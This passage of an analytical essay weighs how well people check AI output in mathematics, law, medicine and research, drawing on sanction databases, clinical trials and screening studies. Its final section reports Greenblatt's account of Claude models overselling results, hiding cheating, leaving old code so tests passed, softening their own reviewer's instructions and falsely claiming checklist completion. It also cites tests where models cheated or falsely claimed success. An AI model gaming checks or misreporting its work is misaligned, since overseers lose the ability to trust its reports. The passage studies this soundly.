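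Outside mathematicians have so far examined only part of the rest. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some of the proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones, and worries most about the results without Lean proofs. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field, number theory, and thought seven were relevant. Only one of those seven had a Lean proof. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. A Lean proof could have confirmed that the result was true without making the paper easier to follow.

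Formalising a proof takes less effort than one might expect. OpenAI said its model took about 88 hours to produce its claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid motion, and another 17 hours to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Some proofs will be much harder to formalise because they rely on areas of mathematics that nobody has yet written in Lean. OpenAI could still have waited, and Alex Townsend of Cornell University thinks it should have announced the verified manuscripts first.

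The release shows that the share of errors a check removes depends on how many results it is applied to, as well as how strict it is. If Lean catches every invalid proof, and the 42 per cent of results that OpenAI formalised were a random sample, Lean would have removed 42 per cent of the invalid proofs. The much cruder tests in SWE-bench Verified caught 60 to 70 per cent of wrong patches, because they ran on every patch. The 42 per cent figure for invalid proofs is only illustrative, since the real sample was not random and OpenAI may have checked the other results in less strict ways.

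### Whether software is the easiest field

Formalised mathematics is a strong counterexample to the first premise of the best-case argument, that no field has better checks than software. A machine-checked proof covers every case, and the part a person must read is usually far shorter than the whole work. Formal verification can do the same for code, but few large programs have a complete formal specification.

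This arguably compares the most easily checked part of mathematics with the whole of software. Most mathematicians still write proofs in prose, which nobody can run on a test input. When OpenAI submitted its model's attempts at ten research problems in February 2026, it acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. Mathematics therefore includes some of the easiest work to check and some that is probably harder to check than an ordinary pull request.

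The argument can still hold despite this, because it only needs software to be easier to check than law or medicine. It loses some force as a crucial case, since software would no longer be the most-likely case. OpenAI's release is some evidence from the easier field, where more than half the main results were also published without the best available check. But it is a single release by a company with reasons to publish quickly.

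Variation within software is a bigger problem for the argument. Porting Bun, extending Stannard's parser and adding a feature to an old billing system are all coding. A reviewer can compare nearly any behaviour of the port with the old program's, but someone must first decide what the billing feature should do. In this respect the port is more like a Lean proof than like the billing feature. Evidence of weak review in ordinary pull requests is therefore a poor guide to how well people can check a port, and the port's success is no reason to stop reading ordinary pull requests.

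Tasks in other fields vary in the same way. An accountant who has an AI system move last year's accounts into a new format can compare every total with the old one, but has nothing to compare the answer with when the system values a start-up. Reformatting the accounts may well be easier to check than most programming, even if accounting as a whole is harder to check. Predictions from software to another field are safer between tasks that have a similar share of the specification written in advance and leave a person a similar amount to read.

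## Court filings with invented citations

The citations in a legal brief, the written argument that a party files with a court, are very easy to check, even though a brief can't be compiled like code. Lawyers support their points by citing earlier decisions, and each citation gives a case's name and where to find it. Looking one up takes a minute or two. Westlaw and Lexis are the main paid databases. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools for the same purpose from the non-profit Free Law Project.

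The best-known failure to do this is *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawsuit against an airline. In June 2023, Kevin Castel, a federal judge in Manhattan, imposed a $5,000 penalty after two lawyers filed a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. He attached one of them, "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", to his ruling. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Westlaw and Lexis copied the text of the fake case from the ruling into their collections, with links to other fake cases, and took a few days to remove it. A lawyer who looked up Varghese during those days could have found it.

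Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, has since collected court decisions from around the world about such material in *AI Hallucination Cases*. The database held 129 cases in about May 2025 (The Decoder, *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). In October 2026, Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American entries, of which 885 (59 per cent) involved people representing themselves and 587 (39 per cent) involved lawyers. The entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

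The worldwide number of cases has started to fall. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third, and reports that Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools. Part of the fall may be due to a delay in finding cases. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November, but by then it had only 117 for the fourth quarter, so some of the additions were probably older decisions. Judges may also be writing less about a problem that is no longer new, and the database leaves out decisions that mention the problem only in passing.

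### Why nobody looked

In *Garner v. Kadince*, which the Utah Court of Appeals decided in May 2025, an unlicensed law clerk at a firm had used ChatGPT to get citations for a petition. According to Charlotin's summary, neither of the lawyers responsible reviewed the petition before the firm filed it. They said they had not known about the use of AI, and the firm had no policy on it. The opposing side showed that one of the cases, "Royer v. Nelson", existed only in ChatGPT's output. The lawyers admitted fault, and the database records a penalty of $1,000.

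These lawyers did not look up the citations or even read the petition. They had delegated the work to a clerk, who delegated part of it to ChatGPT without their knowledge.

A court made similar errors in *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*, a case about teaching in Mississippi's public schools. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a federal judge's temporary order that cited a non-existent appeal decision, misquoted the state's legislation and relied on statements from people who did not exist. The judge's court explained that a law clerk had used a generative AI tool and that the draft should never have entered the record, and it called the errors "clerical". In October 2026 the Fifth Circuit appeal court disagreed, vacated a later injunction and gave the case to a different judge.

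Some lawyers knew they were using AI and trusted the product. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) quotes a lawyer who had hesitated over AI until the vendor's training sessions reassured his firm. Another party relied on a post in which the company behind Lexis claimed that its AI tool gave "hallucination-free" linked citations, and the attorney was fined $3,500. The company has since removed that wording from the post. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) found several court records in which other lawyers said they lacked the time.

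Some lawyers went on citing fake cases after a warning, which neither misplaced trust nor ignorance explains. In *LeTennier*, a New York case described in NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*, a lawyer cited many of his fake cases after learning of the problem, then argued that 90 per cent of his citations were accurate. The court fined him $5,000 for the fake cases. In June 2026, Masnick reported in *ai hallucinations* that lawyers for an American campaign group had replaced a brief containing fake cases with a corrected one that contained more.

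### Existence, meaning and soundness

A lookup establishes only that a case exists. Somebody has to read the decision to confirm that it says what the brief claims. Even if every case is real and accurately described, the argument may be bad, perhaps because it overlooks a stronger precedent on the other side. Judging the argument takes knowledge of the law and the client's situation.

Some AI models fail the first check much more often than others. Liu and colleagues gave 92 drafting requests to eight generations of ChatGPT's free default model and looked up more than 8,000 of the resulting citations. Early models invented about 25 per cent of them. The best version from mid-2024 invented 1.23 per cent, but GPT-5.1, from late 2025, invented 6.57 per cent. If each of 20 citations in a brief independently had a 6.57 per cent chance of being invented, about three briefs in four would contain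 at least one fake. At 1.23 per cent, more than one in five would. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, which makes the lookups slower.

These rates may already be out of date. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* reports an analysis, not yet peer reviewed, in which the latest models almost never made up academic sources. That finding may not apply to legal citations, and many people use older models.

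For the second check, Liu and colleagues planted errors in real briefs, added examples of AI-written misdescriptions, and tested whether AI systems could find them. Their best system, GPT-5 with access to legal search tools, reliably spotted non-existent cases. It caught 95.2 per cent of altered quotations and 83.2 per cent of misdescribed decisions, but only 52.8 per cent of wrong page references, partly because it could not get the page numbers. Many of the misdescriptions were simple changes to what a brief said a case had decided, so real ones may be harder to catch.

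The system also raised many false alarms. Overall it caught 84.4 per cent of the errors, but its combined score for precision and recall implies that only about 41 per cent of its warnings were correct. A few of the alarms counted as false may have been correct, since the system found real errors in briefs written before lawyers used language models. Still, a lawyer who has to investigate three warnings to find one or two errors might start dismissing them, as developers do with a code reviewer that raises too many false alarms.

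No test here directly measures how often AI-written arguments are unsound. The closest is Vals AI's *VLAIR*, which put 200 American legal research questions to three specialist legal products and ChatGPT in July 2025. Lawyers and law librarians scored the answers without knowing where they came from. Accuracy ranged from 78 to 81 per cent, with ChatGPT at 80. The legal products scored 6 points higher than ChatGPT for the sources they cited. Most of the systems did worse on questions involving the laws of more than one state or court system.

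Lawyers who answered the same questions without generative AI scored 69 per cent overall, compared with 74 to 78 per cent for the AI products. The lawyers' answers were shorter and may have lost marks for omissions. Still, an AI system that gets a fifth of legal questions wrong may be no worse than the person it replaces. The test did not include the AI tools of Westlaw and Lexis. A better-known study did include such tools and found that they hallucinated 17 to 33 per cent of the time, but LLRX calls it outdated because the tools have improved so much since 2024.

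Removing fake cases or quotation marks from a brief can help it pass an easier check without correcting its claims about the law. According to Vaquill's summary of the order in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, lawyers deleted fake cases but kept the statements of law that those cases were supposed to support, and the court called this a cover-up. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who removed invented quotation marks but left the false legal claims. These briefs resemble software patches that pass the visible tests but fail the withheld ones.

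### What the count leaves out

The database collects errors that somebody caught and a court then discussed. We can't calculate a failure rate from it, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI or how many fake citations go unnoticed. Suppose, to use invented figures, that courts discuss one faulty filing in ten. The 587 American entries involving lawyers would then represent about 5,900 faulty filings. If lawyers had used AI in 100,000 filings, nearly 6 per cent would be faulty, but if they had used it in 10 million, the share would be 0.06 per cent. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are many cases, "all things considered".

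Growth in the count is hard to interpret for the same reason. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) reports a surge in American federal cases brought by people representing themselves and attributes it to generative AI. More AI-assisted filings would produce more fake citations even if each filer checked as carefully as before.

The mix of recorded errors is also misleading, because invented cases are the easiest to expose. Of 3,609 errors that the company LawDistrict analysed, 53 per cent were invented cases, 26 per cent misdescribed cases and 20 per cent false quotations, according to Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings*. Invented cases probably make up a smaller share of the errors in all filings. If opponents and judges noticed half of the invented cases but only a tenth of the other errors, the other errors would outnumber the invented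 cases by more than four to one. A bad argument built on real cases would rarely enter the database.

### Neglect outside coding

These cases are evidence that people neglect checks for reasons that aren't peculiar to coding. A developer may have hundreds of changes to review and can revert a bad one, but a lawyer is personally responsible for a filing and can't quietly take it back. Hundreds of lawyers still skipped a check that takes minutes. By the rule for when a check is worth doing, most of them were probably wrong to skip it, unless they thought they were very unlikely to be caught.

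The penalties were often mild, though. Of the 587 entries for lawyers, Vaquill found a professional sanction in 116 and a monetary penalty or fee award in only 158, with a median of $3,000. Some of the other cases were still undecided. The client can suffer more than the lawyer. NYSBA mentions a New York federal court that entered a default judgment against one party as a sanction.

The evidence shows that some lawyers neglect to check AI work, but not that this is more common in law than in software. The company that doubled its code output recorded how many pull requests humans reviewed. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI-assisted briefs. Lawyers may check 99 of every 100 briefs, and with enough filings the database would still contain hundreds of failures.

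An invented case is a crude error, like code that won't compile, so the difficulty of checking law doesn't explain these lawyers' failure. A citation lookup happens only when somebody decides to do it, whereas a compiler runs on every program. Courts could narrow that gap by running the lookup on every filing as it arrives, but so far they have mostly relied on rules. UNC Law Library reports that Florida's Supreme Court now requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist. Vaquill reports that the Fifth Circuit considered a certification rule for AI use but declined to adopt one.

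### A reader who wants to find mistakes

In a lawsuit, the opposing side reads the brief and gains by finding faults in it, as the respondents did in *Garner*. Most code lacks this safeguard. A colleague reviewing a pull request gains little by proving it wrong, and attackers who search released software for faults have no reason to report them.

A second checker can catch much of what the first neglects to check. Suppose lawyers look up the citations in half of their AI-assisted filings, opponents independently check half of those same filings, and a lookup exposes every fake. The lawyers alone would catch half of the fakes, and the two sides together would catch three-quarters. An opponent may also catch misdescribed cases and weak arguments, which an automated lookup cannot.

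It costs far more for opponents to check a filing's citations than for the filer to check them beforehand. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes a court ordering a lawyer to pay more than $55,000 for the time opposing lawyers had spent on his fabrications. Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* reports an award of more than $66,000 against someone representing themselves. Without such an award, the opposing party pays for checking that the filer should have done.

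The safeguard is also weaker when one side has no lawyer. People representing themselves usually have no access to Westlaw or Lexis and may not know that AI systems invent cases, so they are less likely to catch a lawyer's fake citation. Judges don't always catch what opponents miss. Charlotin lists both the prosecutor and the judge as users of AI in *Payne v. State*, a Georgia case from May 2026, with two invented cases and two misdescribed ones. The state's Supreme Court vacated the judge's order.

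Much legal work has no opponent reading it for errors. A client who receives a letter of advice or a will seldom has anyone else to check it, and a mistake in a will may not be found until the client has died and can no longer correct it.

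## Medical diagnosis with AI advice

When a doctor asks an AI system for a diagnosis, no opponent is looking for mistakes in the answer, and no quick lookup can expose them as it can an invented court case. Suppose the system attributes a patient's chest pain to a strained muscle. To check this, the doctor has to consider other possible causes, such as a blood clot in the lung, and decide whether the patient's history and test results rule them out. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, argues that this takes much the same reasoning as reaching a diagnosis unaided. A scan might settle the question, but it takes time and money. If the doctor accepts a wrong answer, the doctor may learn of it only months later, or never if the patient goes to another hospital.

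Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation. To measure it in medicine, researchers often plant errors in the advice they give doctors, so they know in advance which advice is wrong.

### Trials with planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate the models' output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes (short written descriptions of patients) and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as the usual references. Half the doctors saw the model's original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had put errors into three of the six. According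 to the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, the errors were subtle but clinically significant, and trained doctors should have been able to identify them.

Three doctors scored the participants' reasoning without knowing which advice each participant had received. The group with sound advice averaged 84.9 per cent and the group with faulty advice 73.3 per cent, a difference of 14.0 points after statistical adjustment. The first group's preferred diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases, compared with 76.1 per cent in the second. These averages appear to cover all six cases, although the advice differed in only three. If the groups did equally well on the other three, the doctors with faulty advice got about 62 per cent of the affected cases right. Only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so those who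 read the faulty advice probably got fewer than 62 per cent right.

Both groups had access to AI advice, so the trial doesn't show whether faulty advice is worse than none. Errors in half the cases are also far more than a doctor would expect from a useful tool. Doctors who noticed one error may have become warier of the rest of the advice. A rare error could be harder to catch, as with the single dangerous command that Anthropic planted among many harmless ones. The course did not stop faulty advice from misleading these doctors, but it may have helped, since, as Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

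Experience partly protects doctors from wrong AI advice. Sánchez's review describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. The belief that the advice came from AI may not fully explain the drop, since another experiment in the review found that the same wrong advice lowered doctors' accuracy by a similar amount when they thought it came from a human expert.

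A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a possible remedy in 2026. Seventy-two doctors trained to use AI worked through six vignettes with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained serious errors in three of the vignettes. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks, plus an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. The rating averaged assessments by three language models from different families. Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who didn't (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The rating does a similar job to an AI code reviewer and has a similar weakness, since all three models could make the same mistake, and a green light on a wrong diagnosis might make a doctor less careful than having no light.

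### Explanations and citations

If checking a diagnosis means redoing the reasoning, a system that shows its reasoning might make the check easier. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output, and left the model's errors in. Step-by-step explanations raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with working alone. The other two kinds, a diagnosis with little or no explanation and a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, made smaller differences that could be due to chance.

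Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explanations help doctors find and correct the model's errors, but their figures for the model's wrong diagnoses provide little support for this. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning gave the same wrong diagnosis as the model 30.4 per cent of the time. Those who saw little or no reasoning repeated its error 25.0 per cent of the time when the accompanying text was correct and 30.6 per cent when it wasn't. The explanations may have helped mainly by making radiologists more likely to accept correct diagnoses. With the ranked list, radiologists gave the model's wrong first choice 63.3 or 80.0 per cent of the time, depending on the text. These figures are only a rough guide to automation bias, because the model was wrong on partly different cases in each format and a radiologist can reach the same wrong answer unaided. Explanations also made little difference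 in an earlier trial. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that clinicians who received systematically biased predictions were right 61.7 per cent of the time, and 63.9 per cent when explanations were added, a difference that could be due to chance.

Citations can also mislead. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 46 doctors using CORA, an AI system that answers questions about skin disease and cites passages from guidelines and a textbook. Each doctor answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. For each question, they then saw CORA's answer, judged whether the cited passages supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent, though some of the gain may have come from thinking again.

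In 48 of the 736 decisions, the doctor had the right answer and CORA had a wrong one. The doctors kept their own answer in 31 of these 48 decisions (64.6 per cent). They kept it in 23 of the 25 decisions where no passage seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one did. These numbers are small, and the supportive-looking passages were not randomly assigned. Still, the mistake resembles one in the court filings, where a real case can appear to support a claim that it doesn't.

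The study's counts also imply a detection rate of 34 per cent, since the doctors ended up with the right answer in 31 of the 92 decisions where CORA was wrong. But they also ended up with a wrong answer in 67 decisions where CORA was right. Doctors with CORA were therefore wrong 17.4 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for CORA alone and 29.2 per cent for the doctors alone. The formula for residual error in the first section holds only if checking never makes the work worse, which was not the case here. These results don't justify leaving real patients to CORA, because the study used exam-style questions for which CORA had already found enough relevant material.

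Every doctor in this study had committed to an answer before seeing CORA's, which probably helped them resist its mistakes. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which doctors deferred more to an AI system when they saw its recommendation first. Asking doctors to write down a diagnosis before they see the AI's is a simple precaution, but it takes up some of the time the AI was supposed to save.

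### The MASAI trial

Mammogram readings are hard to check, so many breast-cancer screening programmes, including Germany's, have two radiologists read every mammogram independently, a practice that began long before AI. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that radiologists interpret hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer, and that many programmes are short of radiologists. Even with two readers, the German programme detected only about 70 to 72 per cent of cancers between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

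The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether software could take over some of this work. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, the software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

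The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which screening did not detect and which appear before the next screening or within two years of a woman's last one. Readers missed some that were already visible at screening, while others grew later. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The detection figures in the first row below come from an earlier analysis of the same women, which Sánchez summarises.

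| | Two radiologists | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Share of these cancers that screening found | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 per cent. So they found more cancers with far less reading, and without raising more false alarms.

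News reports of the trial, including Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), describe a 12 per cent reduction in interval cancers, but the margin of error runs from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20 per cent or more, and it did. It therefore shows that AI-supported reading was not much worse on this measure and may well have been better.

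The extra cancers found at screening don't prove a benefit either. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the patient, and finding more of them would raise the detection figures without helping anyone. MASAI did not measure this overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. Reassuringly, screening with AI found a larger share of invasive cancers but not of those still confined to where they began, and the AI group had fewer large or invasive interval cancers.

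### Validating a system instead of checking each answer

A hospital can rely on clinicians to catch an AI system's errors one at a time. It can also test beforehand how patients fare when clinicians and the system work together, as the MASAI trial did for cancer screening. The trial counted the cancers that the software and the radiologists together missed, so its result already includes the radiologists' failures to correct the software.

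Those failures may be common. Sánchez describes a study in which ten British screening readers found a median of 71 per cent of certain cancers unaided, but only 39 per cent when using AI support that had failed to flag them. A screening programme could still become safer, even as its radiologists got worse at catching the software's mistakes, if the software missed few cancers. Suppose readers working alone find 74 of every 100 cancers. The software flags 90 of the 100, and the readers confirm 85 per cent of those but find only 40 per cent of the ten it misses. They now find about 80. These figures are invented, apart from the 40 per cent, which is close to the British result.

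Software teams tend to have better checks on each piece of work and weaker evidence about the whole system. The tests in SWE-bench Verified caught wrong patches at about twice the rate at which the doctors using CORA recovered from its wrong answers, though the tasks are too different for a close comparison. But a coding agent's benchmark score doesn't measure what happens to a project after it accepts the code. At the company that doubled its output, engineers adopted the tools first, and outside researchers later looked for harm in records that were insufficient to show whether there was any.

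Validation was practical in screening partly because the task is narrow. Every mammogram is checked for signs of cancer, and women who have it will usually be diagnosed within a few years. The evidence also came in stages. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, first ran an AI system on the earlier mammograms of 429 women who were later diagnosed with interval cancers. MASAI's researchers then confirmed that cancer detection was no lower with AI support among the first 80,033 participants, and later reported on interval cancers.

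All this took nearly five years from the first participant, and strictly speaking, the evidence applies to only one version of the software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that a newer version than the one used in MASAI gave the top risk score to 93.5 per cent of cancers found at screening, up from 87.1 per cent. This looks like an improvement, but it also changes which women get a second reader. A five-year trial would be useless for a coding agent whose model changes every few months. But many software faults show up within days or weeks, so a randomised trial of skipping human review could be much shorter.

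A trial can also miss effects that build up with use. In colonoscopy, software marks possible growths on the live image, and the doctor can check each one by looking closer. Sánchez cites a randomised trial of 685 patients in which the software raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent. But at four Polish centres, doctors' detection rate in colonoscopies without such software fell from 28.4 per cent in the three months before it was introduced to 22.4 per cent afterwards. Something else may have caused the fall, but if the software did, the doctors were becoming less able to notice growths it missed.

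Hospitals do not always validate AI systems before using them. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a model made by the company Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. According to Sánchez, a later study of 38,455 hospital stays found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. Clinicians had used it routinely without recognising how poor it was. Each of them saw one alert at a time and could not work out the overall miss rate from any single alert.

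### General-purpose models in medical use

Doctors can also consult general-purpose models such as ChatGPT themselves. *Artificial intelligence in otolaryngology* contrasts these models, whose reliability may vary from one clinical setting to another, with systems built and validated for one diagnostic task. Most research on general-purpose models tests the model alone. Chanda and colleagues cite a review of 519 studies of language models in healthcare, over 95 per cent of which used accuracy as their main measure.

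A model's accuracy does not reliably predict how well doctors do with it. In a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez describes, 50 American doctors worked through difficult vignettes. The median score was 76 per cent for doctors with access to GPT-4 and 74 per cent for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The researchers suggest that doctors may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but they did not test either explanation. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions a later randomised trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved doctors' performance on patient-care tasks.

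Researchers can test a language model in real care if they give it a defined job. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of PreA, a chatbot that helps when patients move from primary care to a specialist. To check whether doctors were copying PreA's assessments, the researchers compared the notes of doctors who had its help with those of doctors who didn't, and found them almost indistinguishable. This suggests that the doctors weren't copying, but it doesn't measure how many of the chatbot's errors they caught.

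None of these trials validates informal use in the way that MASAI validated screening software. The trials with planted errors each used six written cases with recommendations prepared in advance, and did not follow real patients. In informal use, a doctor chooses what to ask a chatbot and how to word it, the company may change the model the next week, and the hospital may keep no record of the exchange. Sánchez cites a September 2026 opinion article reporting that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against England's health service, had received its first claims in which AI use was a possible factor. The article doesn't establish that AI caused any of the injuries. Like the court decisions in Charlotin's database, the claims can't show how often such use goes wrong.

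Formal and informal use therefore count differently for the best-case argument. Screening programmes compensated for a hard check with two readers and then a large trial, and the argument's fourth premise rules out this kind of compensation. A doctor who consults a chatbot privately has no second reader or trial to rely on, and must catch each mistake alone with a check that is harder than running a test suite.

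## Research done by AI, where experts disagree about what is right

Experts who read the same research paper can disagree about whether its conclusions follow. Often no later evidence shows who was right, whereas those running a breast-cancer screening programme eventually find out which women had cancer. Research is also where the best-case argument matters most for the risks of AI. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading proposal for making extremely capable AI systems safe, in which AI agents would do a growing share of alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend. If people can't check that research, it could lead them to trust a dangerous system.

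### Greenblatt's experience with Claude

In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 oversold their results, skipped parts of the work and sometimes cheated without disclosing it. He had given them difficult tasks, often leaving them to run unsupervised for long periods. This happened mostly on large tasks, tasks outside ordinary software engineering and tasks that a program couldn't easily check. On some kinds of very hard task with no clear way to score the result, he saw cheating well over half the time.

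In one project, several agents worked in parallel on different ways to raise a score, and one blatantly cheated. Greenblatt then had a model merge the approaches and describe how they differed. A close reading of the model's summary would have revealed the cheating, but the model didn't flag it, and he wasted time tuning a combination that included the cheat. When he asked directly, the model immediately identified the cheating.

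In another of his examples, he asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, in which one part can carry on while another waits. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program running the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they ran hadn't changed. In its report, the model presented the leftover code as an "additive approach" that kept the program compatible with older uses.

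Greenblatt's account is one person's experience, with no systematic count of failures. He warns that his workloads are unusual, and he expects people who work closely with a model on typical programming to see far fewer of these problems. He had not seen Anthropic's models lie in a clear and obviously intentional way, and he often couldn't tell whether a failure came from a bad tendency or a lack of skill.

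In the discussion that followed, an AI company employee who considers current models fairly well aligned pointed out that they generally admit mistakes when asked and don't scheme against the people overseeing them. Greenblatt largely agreed. The problems seem to occur in ordinary coding as well as unusual workloads. In another reply, a programmer reported that several times a week Opus 4.6 broke a test and then claimed, without checking, that the test had already been failing.

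Greenblatt estimated about a 70 per cent chance that these problems would be greatly reduced within a year, or at least no longer be a main obstacle to using the models, and about a 45 per cent chance that they would almost disappear. Both estimates assume tasks that are as hard for future models as his were for Opus 4.6. He thought similar problems would very likely persist on tasks where human experts often disagree about the answer.

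The evidence on later models is mixed. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success 29 per cent of the time. The models could not succeed honestly in those tests, so the results are weak evidence of how often models cheat on tasks they can do. Two studies of Claude Opus 4.8, described below, found much less cheating in research.

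### A second AI as reviewer

An obvious remedy is to have another copy of the model inspect the work, much as OpenAI's code reviewer inspects code. Greenblatt found that this usually gave a reasonable picture in simple cases, but he reports four limits. When the working model launched its own reviewer, it sometimes wrote instructions that made the review more lenient. Its write-ups could convince a reviewer that it had achieved something it hadn't, occasionally even when the reviewer had been told to look for that exact form of cheating. Reviewers' ratings could be surprisingly weakly related to real progress, partly because runs with cheating achieved less but looked better. Reviewers were also much more likely to miss cheating unless they had been told to look for it and what kind to expect. Users can't easily give such instructions for an unfamiliar type of work, because they don't yet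 know what the cheating looks like.

Greenblatt gave the model a checklist to complete before it stopped, and required it to consult a reviewer. When a reviewer said that part of the task was missing, the model sometimes cited time constraints that didn't exist. He then blocked it from finishing until it printed a statement that it had completed the checklist, and sometimes it printed the statement without having done so. He estimated that, in the areas with the worst problems, measures he had tailored himself resolved about 80 per cent of one problem and 50 per cent of a related one. They also made the work slower and more bloated.

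He also noticed that reviewers seemed to be worse at judging a project when the agents working on it had already been running their own reviews. The work may have adapted to what a reviewer would accept, just as patches can overfit the tests that a model is allowed to see.

### Two research questions, graded by experts

In peer review, the usual check on research, other specialists read a paper and recommend whether to publish it. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, explain why this is a weak test of AI-written research. In 2014 and 2021, the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the papers the first accepted. These figures imply that each committee accepted about a quarter of the papers, so a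 second committee choosing at random would have rejected about three-quarters of the first one's choices. Peer review therefore does detect quality, but not reliably.

AI-written papers are also cheap to produce, and developers can submit many and report only the successes. If a poor paper had a 10 per cent chance of acceptance (an invented figure), a developer who submitted ten would have a 65 per cent chance of getting at least one accepted.

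Kirgis and colleagues therefore took the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, gave them to AI agents, and asked researchers who had written the submissions to grade the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables is receiving data unlike its training data. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with $3,000 for its own running costs, plus processors for experiments and access to the web.

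The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The experts found the agents' first hypotheses sensible and similar to their own early ideas, but rejected both papers. They scored the paper on personas 2 out of 6 and the paper on tables 1 out of 6.

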